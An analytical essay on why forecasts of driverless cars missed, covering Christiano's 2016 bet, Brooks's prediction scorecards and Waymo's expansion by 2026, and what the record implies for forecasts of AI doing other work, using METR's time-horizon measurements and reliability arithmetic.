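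## Do the missed forecasts prove a slowdown?

Executives and officials gave dates for driverless cars throughout the 2010s, and most of those dates passed without the cars arriving. The missed forecasts show that progress was slower than the forecasters expected, but not that it was slower than before. Many people nevertheless take them as proof that progress slowed after 2015.

A forecaster can be right about how fast cars improve and still be wrong about how good they have to be. Suppose cars drive m miles per failure today, improve by a constant factor g each year, and can do without a driver once they reach M miles per failure. The wait in years is

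t = ln(M/m) / ln(g)

Google's first reported distance between disengagements was 1,244 miles, and Waymo's distance grew by an average factor of roughly 1.6 a year from 2016 to 2020. Starting from 1,244 miles and growing at that rate, the cars would take about four and a half years to reach 10,000 miles and more than nine to reach 100,000. Both thresholds are only illustrations, but a forecaster who assumed the cars needed to reach 10,000 miles when they actually needed to reach 100,000 would be almost five years out, even if progress had never slowed.

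A miss is better evidence of a slowdown if the forecast was no higher than the existing trend. In February 2026, according to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas*, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. At its average pace of the previous two years, Waymo would have reached about 1.3 million, so her target was below the trend. In December the published figure was still "more than 500,000". If Waymo misses the target, its rides will have grown more slowly than before.

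Nobody can apply this test to the forecasts made around 2015, because no public figures show how fast the cars' failure rate was falling before then.

### The best-known forecasts

The table lists well-known forecasts from 2012 to 2019. The forecasts by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, come from Brooks's May 2019 essay *AGI Has Been Delayed* and the reader comments below it. The newspaper headline and Ford's plan come from Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*, published in late 2019. "Limited" means a service in certain places, and "anywhere" means a car that could replace a human driver on ordinary trips.

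| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Limited | First public driverless rides in October 2020 |
| Musk, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" for Teslas | 2017 | Anywhere | Did not happen |
| The Observer, 2015 | "From 2020 you will become a permanent back-seat driver" | 2020 | Anywhere | True only of robotaxi passengers near Phoenix |
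| Anthony Foxx, US transport secretary, 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world within ten years | 2025 | Unclear | Services in parts of some cities, mostly in the US and China |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | One trip | Had not happened by May 2019 |
| Musk, 2017 | People can safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | 2019 | Anywhere | Did not happen |
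| Urmson, before 2019 | Driverless cars so common that his son needs no licence | 2020 | Anywhere | Did not happen |
| Ford, before 2019 | A self-driving car | 2021 | Limited, by late 2019 | Argo AI closed in 2022 without a public driverless service |
| Urmson, 2019 | "Small-scale deployments in the next five years" | 2024 | Limited | Correct |
| Urmson, 2019 | "Tens of thousands of these vehicles on the road" | 2024 | Limited | Waymo had about 2,000 cars in August 2025 |
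| Musk, 2019 | A million cars so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention" | 2020 | Anywhere | Did not happen |

None of the forecasts of a car that drives anywhere has come true. The forecasts of a limited service were much closer. Brin was about three years too early, and the cautious forecast Urmson made in 2019 came true little more than a year later. Urmson's remark about his son's licence was more a hope than a prediction.

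Some forecasts were scaled back before they came due. In 2019 Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that the company had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Ford kept its target date, but Argo AI, which was building the system, then said that the car would work only in one part of a city, would have a capped top speed and would not be for sale.

Brooks and a reader argued about Urmson's forecasts under Brooks's essay. Urmson had told interviewers that driverless cars would join the roads gradually over 30 to 50 years, and Brooks took this as a sobering estimate from someone who knew the work. The reader cited other interviews in which Urmson expected small services, and even tens of thousands of cars, within five years. Brooks answered that the early services would run in restricted areas, where a confused car could stop, and so would not replace human drivers one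 for one. He also said that the world would not go from no driverless cars to tens of thousands in 2020 or 2021. He was right about the numbers, but Waymo opened its restricted service 17 months later, and the reader had reasonably argued that such a service would matter a great deal to people who lived in the area.

The largest collection of missed forecasts is in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), which reviews a 2017 list of 20 forecasts by major executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none of those as fulfilled. This is strong evidence that executives were too optimistic, but weaker than eighteen independent failures would be, because the executives had seen the same demonstrations and feared the same rivals. Brooks also holds that a car that can call a remote human falls short of what the companies had promised, so a more lenient judge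 might count one or two of the eighteen as fulfilled.

### Christiano's bet

Paul Christiano's bet is more informative than most of these forecasts because he gave a probability. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, since everybody he talked to disagreed with him. He put the chance at 60% that April, at 50% to 60% by mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018, years before he lost.

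At even odds, someone with a 60% chance of winning gains 20 cents on average for each dollar staked. If the true chance is 30%, the same bet loses 40 cents on average.

When he lost in July 2023, Christiano wrote that the evidence he had in 2016 justified a probability of 30% to 40%. But he thought that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. This sounds like a poor loser's excuse, yet the arithmetic supports it. Forecasters often compare probabilities as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

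odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5, 30% means about 0.43, and 10% means about 0.11. If the right probability was 30%, Christiano's 60% put the odds 3.5 times too high, and a sceptic's 10% put them almost 4 times too low. If it was 40%, the sceptic's error was clearly larger.

The loss is only modest evidence in favour of the sceptic's estimate. A person who gives an event a 60% chance still accepts a 40% chance that it won't happen. The sceptic put that chance at 90%, so the failure was 2.25 times as likely on the sceptic's view. Making a dozen bets adds almost no evidence, because nearly all of them depended on the same event.

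Christiano's default guess was that the world had turned out about as one should have expected, and that the date of the tenth city depended on many things that could easily have gone differently. He did not claim bad luck, although he thought the pandemic had been a major setback for ride services.

A reader then asked about the next five years. Christiano, who apparently wrote the reply, thought there was an even chance that by January 2026, two and a half years later, ten of the fifty largest US cities would have self-driving cars that the public could hail. He gave the same odds for January 2027 if the service had to cover more than half of the commutes within each city.

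### When did the tenth city open?

By the simplest count, Waymo reached its tenth city on 24 February 2026, about a month after Christiano's median date. It already served Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami, and that day it added Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio* (2026) called this the company's first opening in several cities at once.

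Orlando easily ranks among the fifty largest by metropolitan area, but not by city population, which is only about 330,000. But a count by city limits should also treat San José as a separate city, since it has more people than San Francisco and Waymo was serving it by then. Adding San José brings the total back to ten on the same day.

The date is later than February only under a mixed rule that uses city limits for Orlando but counts San José and San Francisco as one city. The tenth city is then Nashville, where Waymo (2026) announced its first public riders in April. Even under this rule, counting other operators would return the date to February, because Zoox was already carrying passengers in Las Vegas. Tesla's Austin service doesn't affect the count, because Waymo was there too.

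The meaning of "a member of the public" makes a bigger difference. In the four cities that opened in February, Waymo at first carried only a small number of invited people who had downloaded its app, according to Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities*. Two months later, *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, still listed only six places where anyone with a smartphone could hail a robotaxi.

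Waymo opened Dallas to everyone on 4 August and Houston on 20 August, after carrying nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston. But on 8 July it had already claimed that anyone could download the app and ride in "over 10 cities". That claim conflicts with the opening dates unless Waymo was counting suburbs. Even if San Antonio, Orlando and Nashville had all opened fully before August, Dallas would have been only the tenth city open to everyone. If cities count only once anyone can ride, the tenth came at least three years after Christiano's reply, rather than two and a half.

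The February date seems fairer, because it is hard to call 100,000 passengers in one city a private trial. By that date, the 2016 bet missed by a little over two and a half years. Christiano had allowed about seven and a half years to reach ten cities, and it took about ten years.

His stricter version will almost certainly fail. It multiplies the share of days when the weather lets the cars run by the share of commute start and end points inside the service area. A service that ran on 95% of days would have to include about 53% of those points. Waymo serves about 50 of Dallas's roughly 340 square miles. Its Las Vegas area covers 24 square miles, according to AviationPros' *Waymo Expands Autonomous Airport Service in Las Vegas*. Chen (2026), in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*, reported that the service there would start around the main Strip. To reach majority coverage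 in ten cities by January 2027, Waymo would have to suddenly change how it expands.

Almost three years after his post, Christiano apparently returned to the question and judged that deployment had been faster than most technical people expected in 2016, but slower than he had expected. He put it at about his own 20th percentile, meaning that he had given roughly an 80% chance to something faster. By his account, the pace would still have surprised the people who bet against him.

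### Brooks's predictions

Rodney Brooks made his predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he wrote that he had seen an "immense amount of hype" about self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and space travel. Most of his predictions about cars are that something will not happen before a given year. The table shows the ones closest to Christiano's bet.

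| Prediction | No earlier than | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020, and Cruise sold rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Services over larger areas in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, but with dedicated cars |
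| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Fifteen metropolitan areas in late 2026 |
| A service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Service on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | No service yet |

These predictions have held up much better than the executives' promises. In May 2019, when Musk was talking about a million robotaxis, Brooks also predicted that Tesla would have none at the end of 2020. He counted only cars that took paying passengers where they chose, on ordinary streets, without a safety driver, and Tesla had none.

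He was too pessimistic about San Francisco. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service there that looked and felt like the one he had expected no earlier than 2032, "8 years earlier than I predicted". But he said this was not what everyone had been expecting, because remote staff sometimes helped the cars. He also complained that Waymo, unlike a human driver, often chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him right at his house.

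The objection about drop-offs is fair, since the prediction was about arbitrary locations. The objection about remote help has weakened. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people believed the cars needed such help every few miles, but Waymo's California filings for summer 2026 show that its cars stopped for remote assistance about once every 206 miles. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, Brooks accepted services with remote operators when judging his prediction about fifty cities. This was generous, because it made the prediction easier to prove wrong. But if he applied the same rule to San Francisco, he would be wrong by about eight years, or more if Phoenix's suburbs count.

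Brooks declared the fifty-city prediction safe eighteen months early. He reasoned that Waymo would go from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in a single year. But Waymo reached ten areas in February and had 15 by the end of October, so it would need to slightly more than triple that number in 2027. That is still very unlikely, so his conclusion should hold even though his figures were out of date.

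His record also looks better than it would under a stricter format. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2035 can fail only if it happens too soon, and it succeeds if the thing never happens. Only one of the 18 predictions in his table on cars also sets a latest date. Brooks predicted that some major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now considers that prediction in grave danger. He has been open about such cases, and says that overall he was a little too optimistic. But unlike Christiano's medians, his earliest dates don't show when the forecaster thought driverless taxis would probably arrive.

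### Did people in the field believe the promises?

Christiano disputes the usual story that everyone was wildly optimistic. He recalls that in 2016 almost everyone he talked to in technology and universities thought 50% was too high a probability for self-driving cars in ten cities by 2023. The three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars said that estimate seemed crazy.

Nick Rogers of Jaguar Land Rover remembered the same period differently. He told Autocar in 2019 that everybody talking about autonomous cars four years earlier had said they would be here by now. The two memories could both be accurate, since Rogers was describing what people said in public and Christiano was describing what they would bet on in private.

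Companies had reasons to sound more confident than their engineers. Advertising a 30% chance of a product in seven years would not have helped them attract investors and staff. Max Warburton, an analyst at Bernstein Research, thought carmakers' executives were also worn down by constant warnings that they were "dinosaurs" and that technology firms would soon disrupt them. Large investments don't prove that investors expected quick success either. If a successful robotaxi business were worth $1 trillion, a one-in-ten chance of owning it would be worth $100 billion.

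Christiano's evidence also has weaknesses. Three engineers are a very small sample, and he wrote down their views seven years later. His bets are stronger evidence than his memory, since about a dozen people were willing to stake money against him at even odds, but the people who accept a bet are likely to be those who disagree most. At least one leading insider sounded optimistic in public. Urmson, who had run Google's project, hoped that his son would never need a licence.

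Most likely, opinion in the field varied widely and the confident people were easier to hear. In July 2018 a press report could still stand out for its caution, and Brooks called one "more pessimistic than most" in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*.

Public opinion then became too pessimistic. Late in 2019 Autocar suggested that robotaxis might be 10 to 20 years away for anyone who didn't live in Phoenix, but San Francisco had them within three years. Seltz-Axmacher's consensus of at least ten years dates from 2020, the year Waymo opened to the public. The optimists' errors don't prove that progress slowed, any more than these errors prove that it sped up, because both depend on what the forecasters expected.

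### Which extrapolation failed?

Between 2008 and 2015, outsiders could see the mileage totals for self-driving cars rise and the list of things the cars had done at least once grow. The cars had finished ten difficult routes, driven down Lombard Street and carried a blind man to a doctor's office. Neither measure shows how often a car would fail with nobody ready to take over, and that failure rate determines when a company can remove the driver.

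Forecasters went wrong when they extrapolated from a successful demonstration to a dependable service. Someone who saw Google complete its ten routes in 2010 and assumed that most of the work was done would have expected a public service within a few years. Christiano similarly concluded from his own loss that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than it looks from outside.

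Many forecasters also assumed that once driverless cars worked somewhere, they would soon work everywhere and in large numbers. Musk promised a car that could drive itself on any road before any company had a public driverless service on easy roads. Urmson's longer forecasts distinguished between working somewhere and working everywhere, but he still expected tens of thousands of cars within about five years. Waymo took more than five years after opening near Phoenix to reach ten metropolitan areas, because each new place required more testing and each added car cost money.

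Outsiders could not extrapolate the failure rate itself until Google began reporting to California. The earliest improvement they could have measured, from 2015 to 2016, was about fourfold. A forecast that assumed the same gain every year would have predicted more than a million miles per disengagement by 2020, about forty times what Waymo reported. That forecast would have been wrong because improvement slowed, but the fast year it relied on came after 2015.

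## What does the record imply for forecasts of AI in other work?

Google's cars finished ten difficult routes in 2010, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public ten years later. Some people expect AI in other work to follow the same path, with impressive early demonstrations but dependable use only after a decade or more of fixing rare failures. If they are right, predictions that AI will soon do most office work put the date far too early.

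### The argument from self-driving cars

Brooks linked late driverless cars to AGI in the title of his 2019 essay, *AGI Has Been Delayed*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any mental work a person can do. Bouchard (2023), in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, argued that driving seems to need much less intelligence than AGI, so if AGI were going to arrive by 2030 or 2035, a car that can drive anywhere should probably have existed by 2023. A commenter, Steven Byrnes, replied that a lot can happen in twelve years. In December 2011, neural networks were still a minor part of AI research.

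In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Timothy B. Lee (2025) wrote that the AI industry felt a lot like the self-driving industry of 2018. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans, and Lee was excited because he thought large-scale commercial use was about to begin. In October 2026, Waymo's whole fleet was about 4,000 cars. The shortfall is a good warning against trusting announcements, but it is little evidence of how hard AI's remaining problems are.

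Karpathy made the most detailed case for applying the driving record to other work in October 2025, in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He expected AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software on their own, to need about ten years to work as well as an employee or intern. He said there is a large "demo-to-product gap" where failure does too much harm. This applies to driving and also to software that people depend on, since one mistake can leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people. He thinks a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time is only the start, because each additional nine of reliability (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work.

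The ten-year figure is much less precise than this argument. Karpathy said the problems looked solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me". Lee agreed with him that month in Understanding AI, but gave another reason to expect delay. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s but did not use them widely until the 1920s, because owners had to redesign the buildings and learn by trial and error. Companies may similarly need years to reorganise around AI, even if it becomes reliable soon.

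Second Thoughts explains that forecasters might underestimate the work in both fields because engineers discover some of the hard problems only after they have solved easier ones. A car has to stay in its lane before engineers can see how it handles blowing rubbish, and it has to handle rubbish before it can drive enough miles to meet many fire crews. Similarly, AI agents may have to finish day-long tasks before anyone can see how they fail at month-long ones.

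The delay that the analogy predicts depends on which demonstration starts the count. Karpathy pointed to a self-driving truck that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1986, 34 years before Waymo opened near Phoenix. Google completed its ten routes ten years before that opening, Karpathy had his own perfect ride about six years before it, and Steve Mahan rode in Austin five years before it. Nobody has shown which of these demonstrations today's AI agents most resemble.

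### Average performance and worst moments

In 2022, Alyssa Vance asked why AI had advanced so quickly in language and images while self-driving cars seemed stuck. She argued in *Humans are very reliable agents* that researchers score most models on their average performance, whereas a self-driving car has to match human drivers in the worst case. A program that reads 99.9% of handwritten digits correctly is among the best on the standard test. A car with the same error rate that made 100 decisions per mile would kill someone about every ten miles if each error were fatal.

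Vance used the same 100 decisions per mile to estimate how reliable human drivers are. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, or one fatal decision in ten billion. She compared this with text-generating models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that was working on worst-case performance. The models failed about three times in 100,000, so by her measure human drivers were about 300,000 times as reliable.

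Readers objected that drivers make few life-or-death decisions, because they can correct most mistakes a moment later. Suppose a car makes the right decision 99.95% of the time, so it is wrong once in 2,000 decisions. If its mistakes are independent and a crash requires three in a row, the chance of a crash would be (1/2,000)³, or one in eight billion, which is close to Vance's human standard.

In practice, mistakes are often not independent. Uber's test car in Tempe had several chances to correct its perception of Elaine Herzberg, but the same fault prevented it each time.

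Waymo's later record suggests that engineers can nonetheless reach very high reliability with imperfect parts. By June 2026 its cars had been in three crashes with a serious or fatal injury. Assuming 100 decisions per mile, that is one in about nine billion decisions, compared with one in about 470 million for the human benchmark. Any one network in the car is very unlikely to be right that often. But the car also has several kinds of sensor, a separate program that checks its path, and remote staff who respond to its requests for help. Vance was right about what makes driving hard, but a single model's error rate was a poor guide to how long it would take to build a safe car.

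She also gave an example from her own work on an AI system for McDonald's drive-throughs. The company did not let the language model write any replies, and people approved every line beforehand. Like a robotaxi's operating domain, this kind of restriction makes a system dependable by reducing what it has to do.

Self-driving cars and language models also fail in similar ways. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* notes that a car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the sun is at a different angle, and that a language model may change its answer when a user reorders the words of a question. Engineers in both fields find such failures hard to predict. The failures matter less if someone can catch them in time.

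### Work that people can check

Paul Christiano drew only modest conclusions from the bet he lost in 2023. He thinks most jobs are unlike driving, which consists of many easy minutes and a few moments when the driver must not make a mistake. Software engineers can think for as long as they like, test their code and correct it before anyone uses it. He therefore saw little reason to expect unreliability to hold back AI in software engineering as much as it held back self-driving cars.

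Checking an AI's work before it is used can make the work more reliable without any improvement in the AI. If an agent's code is wrong 10% of the time and tests catch nine out of ten errors, 1% of its work still contains an error. A reviewer who independently catches nine out of ten of the remaining errors reduces this to 0.1%. Passengers in a driverless car can't check its work this way, because they don't get to review a turn before the car makes it.

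Karpathy's example of leaked personal data shows the limits of this reply. Tests may miss a security hole because nobody thought to check for it, and a reviewer may overlook it for the same reason. Patel also put the average human driver's record at one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about seven years, and suggested that a coding agent would do the equivalent amount of work in much less time. The analogy with driving is therefore strongest for code that runs banks or power stations, and much weaker for a draft that somebody will read before using it.

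Christiano also warned against assuming that driving is an easy problem that AI should solve long before it can do an engineer's job. Evolution has made people very good at seeing and reacting quickly, so these abilities feel easy to us but may be as hard for a machine as doing science. If they are, Bouchard's argument loses its main premise. Bouchard considered this possibility highly plausible.

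Driving could also lag behind other AI because a car has limited computing power. A language model in a data centre can run on many chips and take a minute to answer, but a car at 65 mph travels about 29 metres every second. Bouchard called this the most plausible objection to the argument, though he wondered why Tesla didn't try filling a car's boot with processors. One reason is the energy they would use. If an electric car used 7.5 kilowatts to drive at 30 mph and the processors used another 5, its range would fall by 40%. Waymo has dealt with the limit by training large models and then teaching smaller ones to copy them, so the limit makes driving harder but not impossible.

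Driverless cars are also only one case. We would expect their late arrival whether the need for reliability holds back every use of AI or only fast, dangerous, physical work. Forecasters need evidence from other kinds of work to tell which is true.

### How fast do other abilities improve?

The most direct comparison is *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR first applied this measure to software and research tasks, then extended it to mathematics, science questions, computer use and driving.

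The driving series covers Tesla's driver-assistance software, "Full Self-Driving". The data come from the website Tesla FSD Tracker, which combines surveys with records from two independent apps. For each version of the software, METR took the average distance between disengagements, left out versions with too few miles, and gave city and motorway driving equal weight. It converted miles into hours by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on motorways.

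The formula for trips without a failure works for hours as well as miles. If a car averages m hours between disengagements, setting its chance of success to one half gives the horizon

h = m · ln 2 ≈ 0.69m

For example, a car that averaged 300 miles between disengagements, with half of those miles on motorways, would average 7.5 hours between disengagements and have a horizon of about 5.2 hours.

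On this measure, Tesla's system doubled its horizon about every 20 months. Horizons for the software and reasoning tasks in the comparison doubled every two to six months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later put the doubling time on an updated set of software tasks at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The table compares these rates with Waymo's figures for California and Phoenix.

| Measure | Doubling time | Factor per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
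|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 | 1.8 years |
| Software tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 | 10 months |
| Tesla's driver assistance | 20 months | 1.5 | 5.5 years |
| Waymo, miles per disengagement, 2016–2020 | 19 months | 1.6 | 5 years |
| Waymo, miles per airbag crash near Phoenix, since 2019 | about 32 months | 1.3 | about 9 years |

Driver assistance is a poor stand-in for driverless operation. As METR acknowledges, owners may use it only on roads where they trust it. A driver's takeover also counts as a failure even where a robotaxi could have stopped and asked remote staff for help. And a company that relies on a human driver can leave the hardest situations to the driver. Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo argues in Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* that cars that need human supervision will never naturally evolve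 into robotaxis. He has an interest in saying so because Waymo competes with Tesla, but Tesla's late start with robotaxis fits his view.

The level of METR's driving series is therefore a poor guide to the best cars. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, but could not include it because Waymo does not publish the necessary data. At 30 mph, Waymo's 30,000 miles per disengagement in 2020 would give a horizon of about 690 hours, or four months of full-time work. This figure is very rough because of how California defines a disengagement. Still, it suggests that driving needed a horizon of months before a company could remove the driver, while a software agent may be useful with a horizon of hours if somebody checks its work.

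The growth rate is more trustworthy than the level, because Waymo's disengagements give almost the same rate as Tesla's, and Waymo's crashes give a slower one. Driving seems to have improved much more slowly than AI's performance on software tasks. If AI must become 100 times as reliable to do a job, that would take about ten years at the yearly rate for Waymo's disengagements, and between one and a half and four years at the rates for software tasks. This assumes that reliability grows as fast as the horizon, and that real jobs are like METR's tasks.

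In METR's comparison, AI time horizons for using a computer by sight and mouse were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they grew at similar rates. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, including Tesla's slow series. Most of its other data came from benchmarks, which are easier to train for than real work, and researchers may choose benchmarks where they expect rapid progress. Jobs such as nursing and management may be more like driving than like a mathematics contest.

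### From half the time to nearly always

Few employers would keep somebody who finished only half of their tasks. A 2025 essay gives this as one reason companies had not automated jobs made up of short tasks, even though the best models could do some hour-long ones (*Where's my ten minute AGI?*).

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about one-fifth of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Both lengths grew at a similar rate. Models also did much worse on "messier" tasks with less structure.

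METR's curve shows how the gap might widen at higher success rates. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · log₂(h / t)

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averaged about 0.6 on METR's own tasks, which gives the fivefold gap at 80%. The table applies the curve to a horizon of 16 hours, the lower limit that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The last column assumes instead that failures come at random at a constant rate, as in the driving formula.

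| Success rate | Task length on METR's curve | Task length at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 20 seconds | 83 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolated far beyond METR's measurements, so they can't be treated as facts about the model. But they show that a system could look able to do two days' work and still be unreliable at tasks that take a few minutes. Karpathy described this gap between a demonstration and a product.

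The same curve also gives an estimate of how long the gap would last. On a task of fixed length, cutting the odds of failure tenfold takes about 3.8 doublings of the horizon. That is roughly two years at the doubling time since 2019, and less than one year at the rate since 2024. Each nine would take the same time, as Karpathy's rule implies if effort is constant, but far less than the roughly five years Waymo took to increase its miles per disengagement tenfold. His rule could therefore be right even if his estimate of ten years is too long. That estimate could also be too short for jobs that need many more nines than METR's tasks can measure.

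Even a long time horizon at high reliability would not be enough to automate a job. METR compares its horizon to the work of a new employee or outside contractor who knows little about the organisation. Someone who has worked there for years may finish the same task much faster, because the newcomer spends much of the time learning what colleagues already know.

### What the growth of robotaxis changes

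Vance and Bouchard wrote when hardly anyone could hail a driverless car, before Waymo's service spread to 15 metropolitan areas. No company has a car that can drive anywhere a person can, so Bouchard's premise is still true in a strict sense. But driverless cars became useful without meeting that standard, and AI could likewise take over much of an office's work long before it can do everything a person can.

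The growth also weakens any forecast based on the quiet years. Someone who expected in 2022 that robotaxis would spend another decade in testing would have failed to predict the rapid growth that began soon afterwards. A long period with few dependable AI products in a profession would therefore be poor evidence that none was close.

Part of the delay came from the cars themselves. Patel pointed out that another copy of an AI model costs far less than another vehicle, and Karpathy agreed that anything purely digital is "a million times easier" than anything physical. Waymo had to buy cars and test them in each new city, whereas a company with a reliable software agent could sell it to customers everywhere without doing either. So Waymo's work on reducing failures before 2020 is a better guide to other AI than its expansion afterwards.

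Patel also suggested that general AI models now come with the perception and common sense that self-driving engineers had to build, so putting AI into a new line of work may be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy was unconvinced, because these models still make many mistakes and have gaps that somebody must fill. Waymo's experience in 2026 gives some support to both views, since it spread quickly to new cities but had repeated trouble with motorway construction zones.
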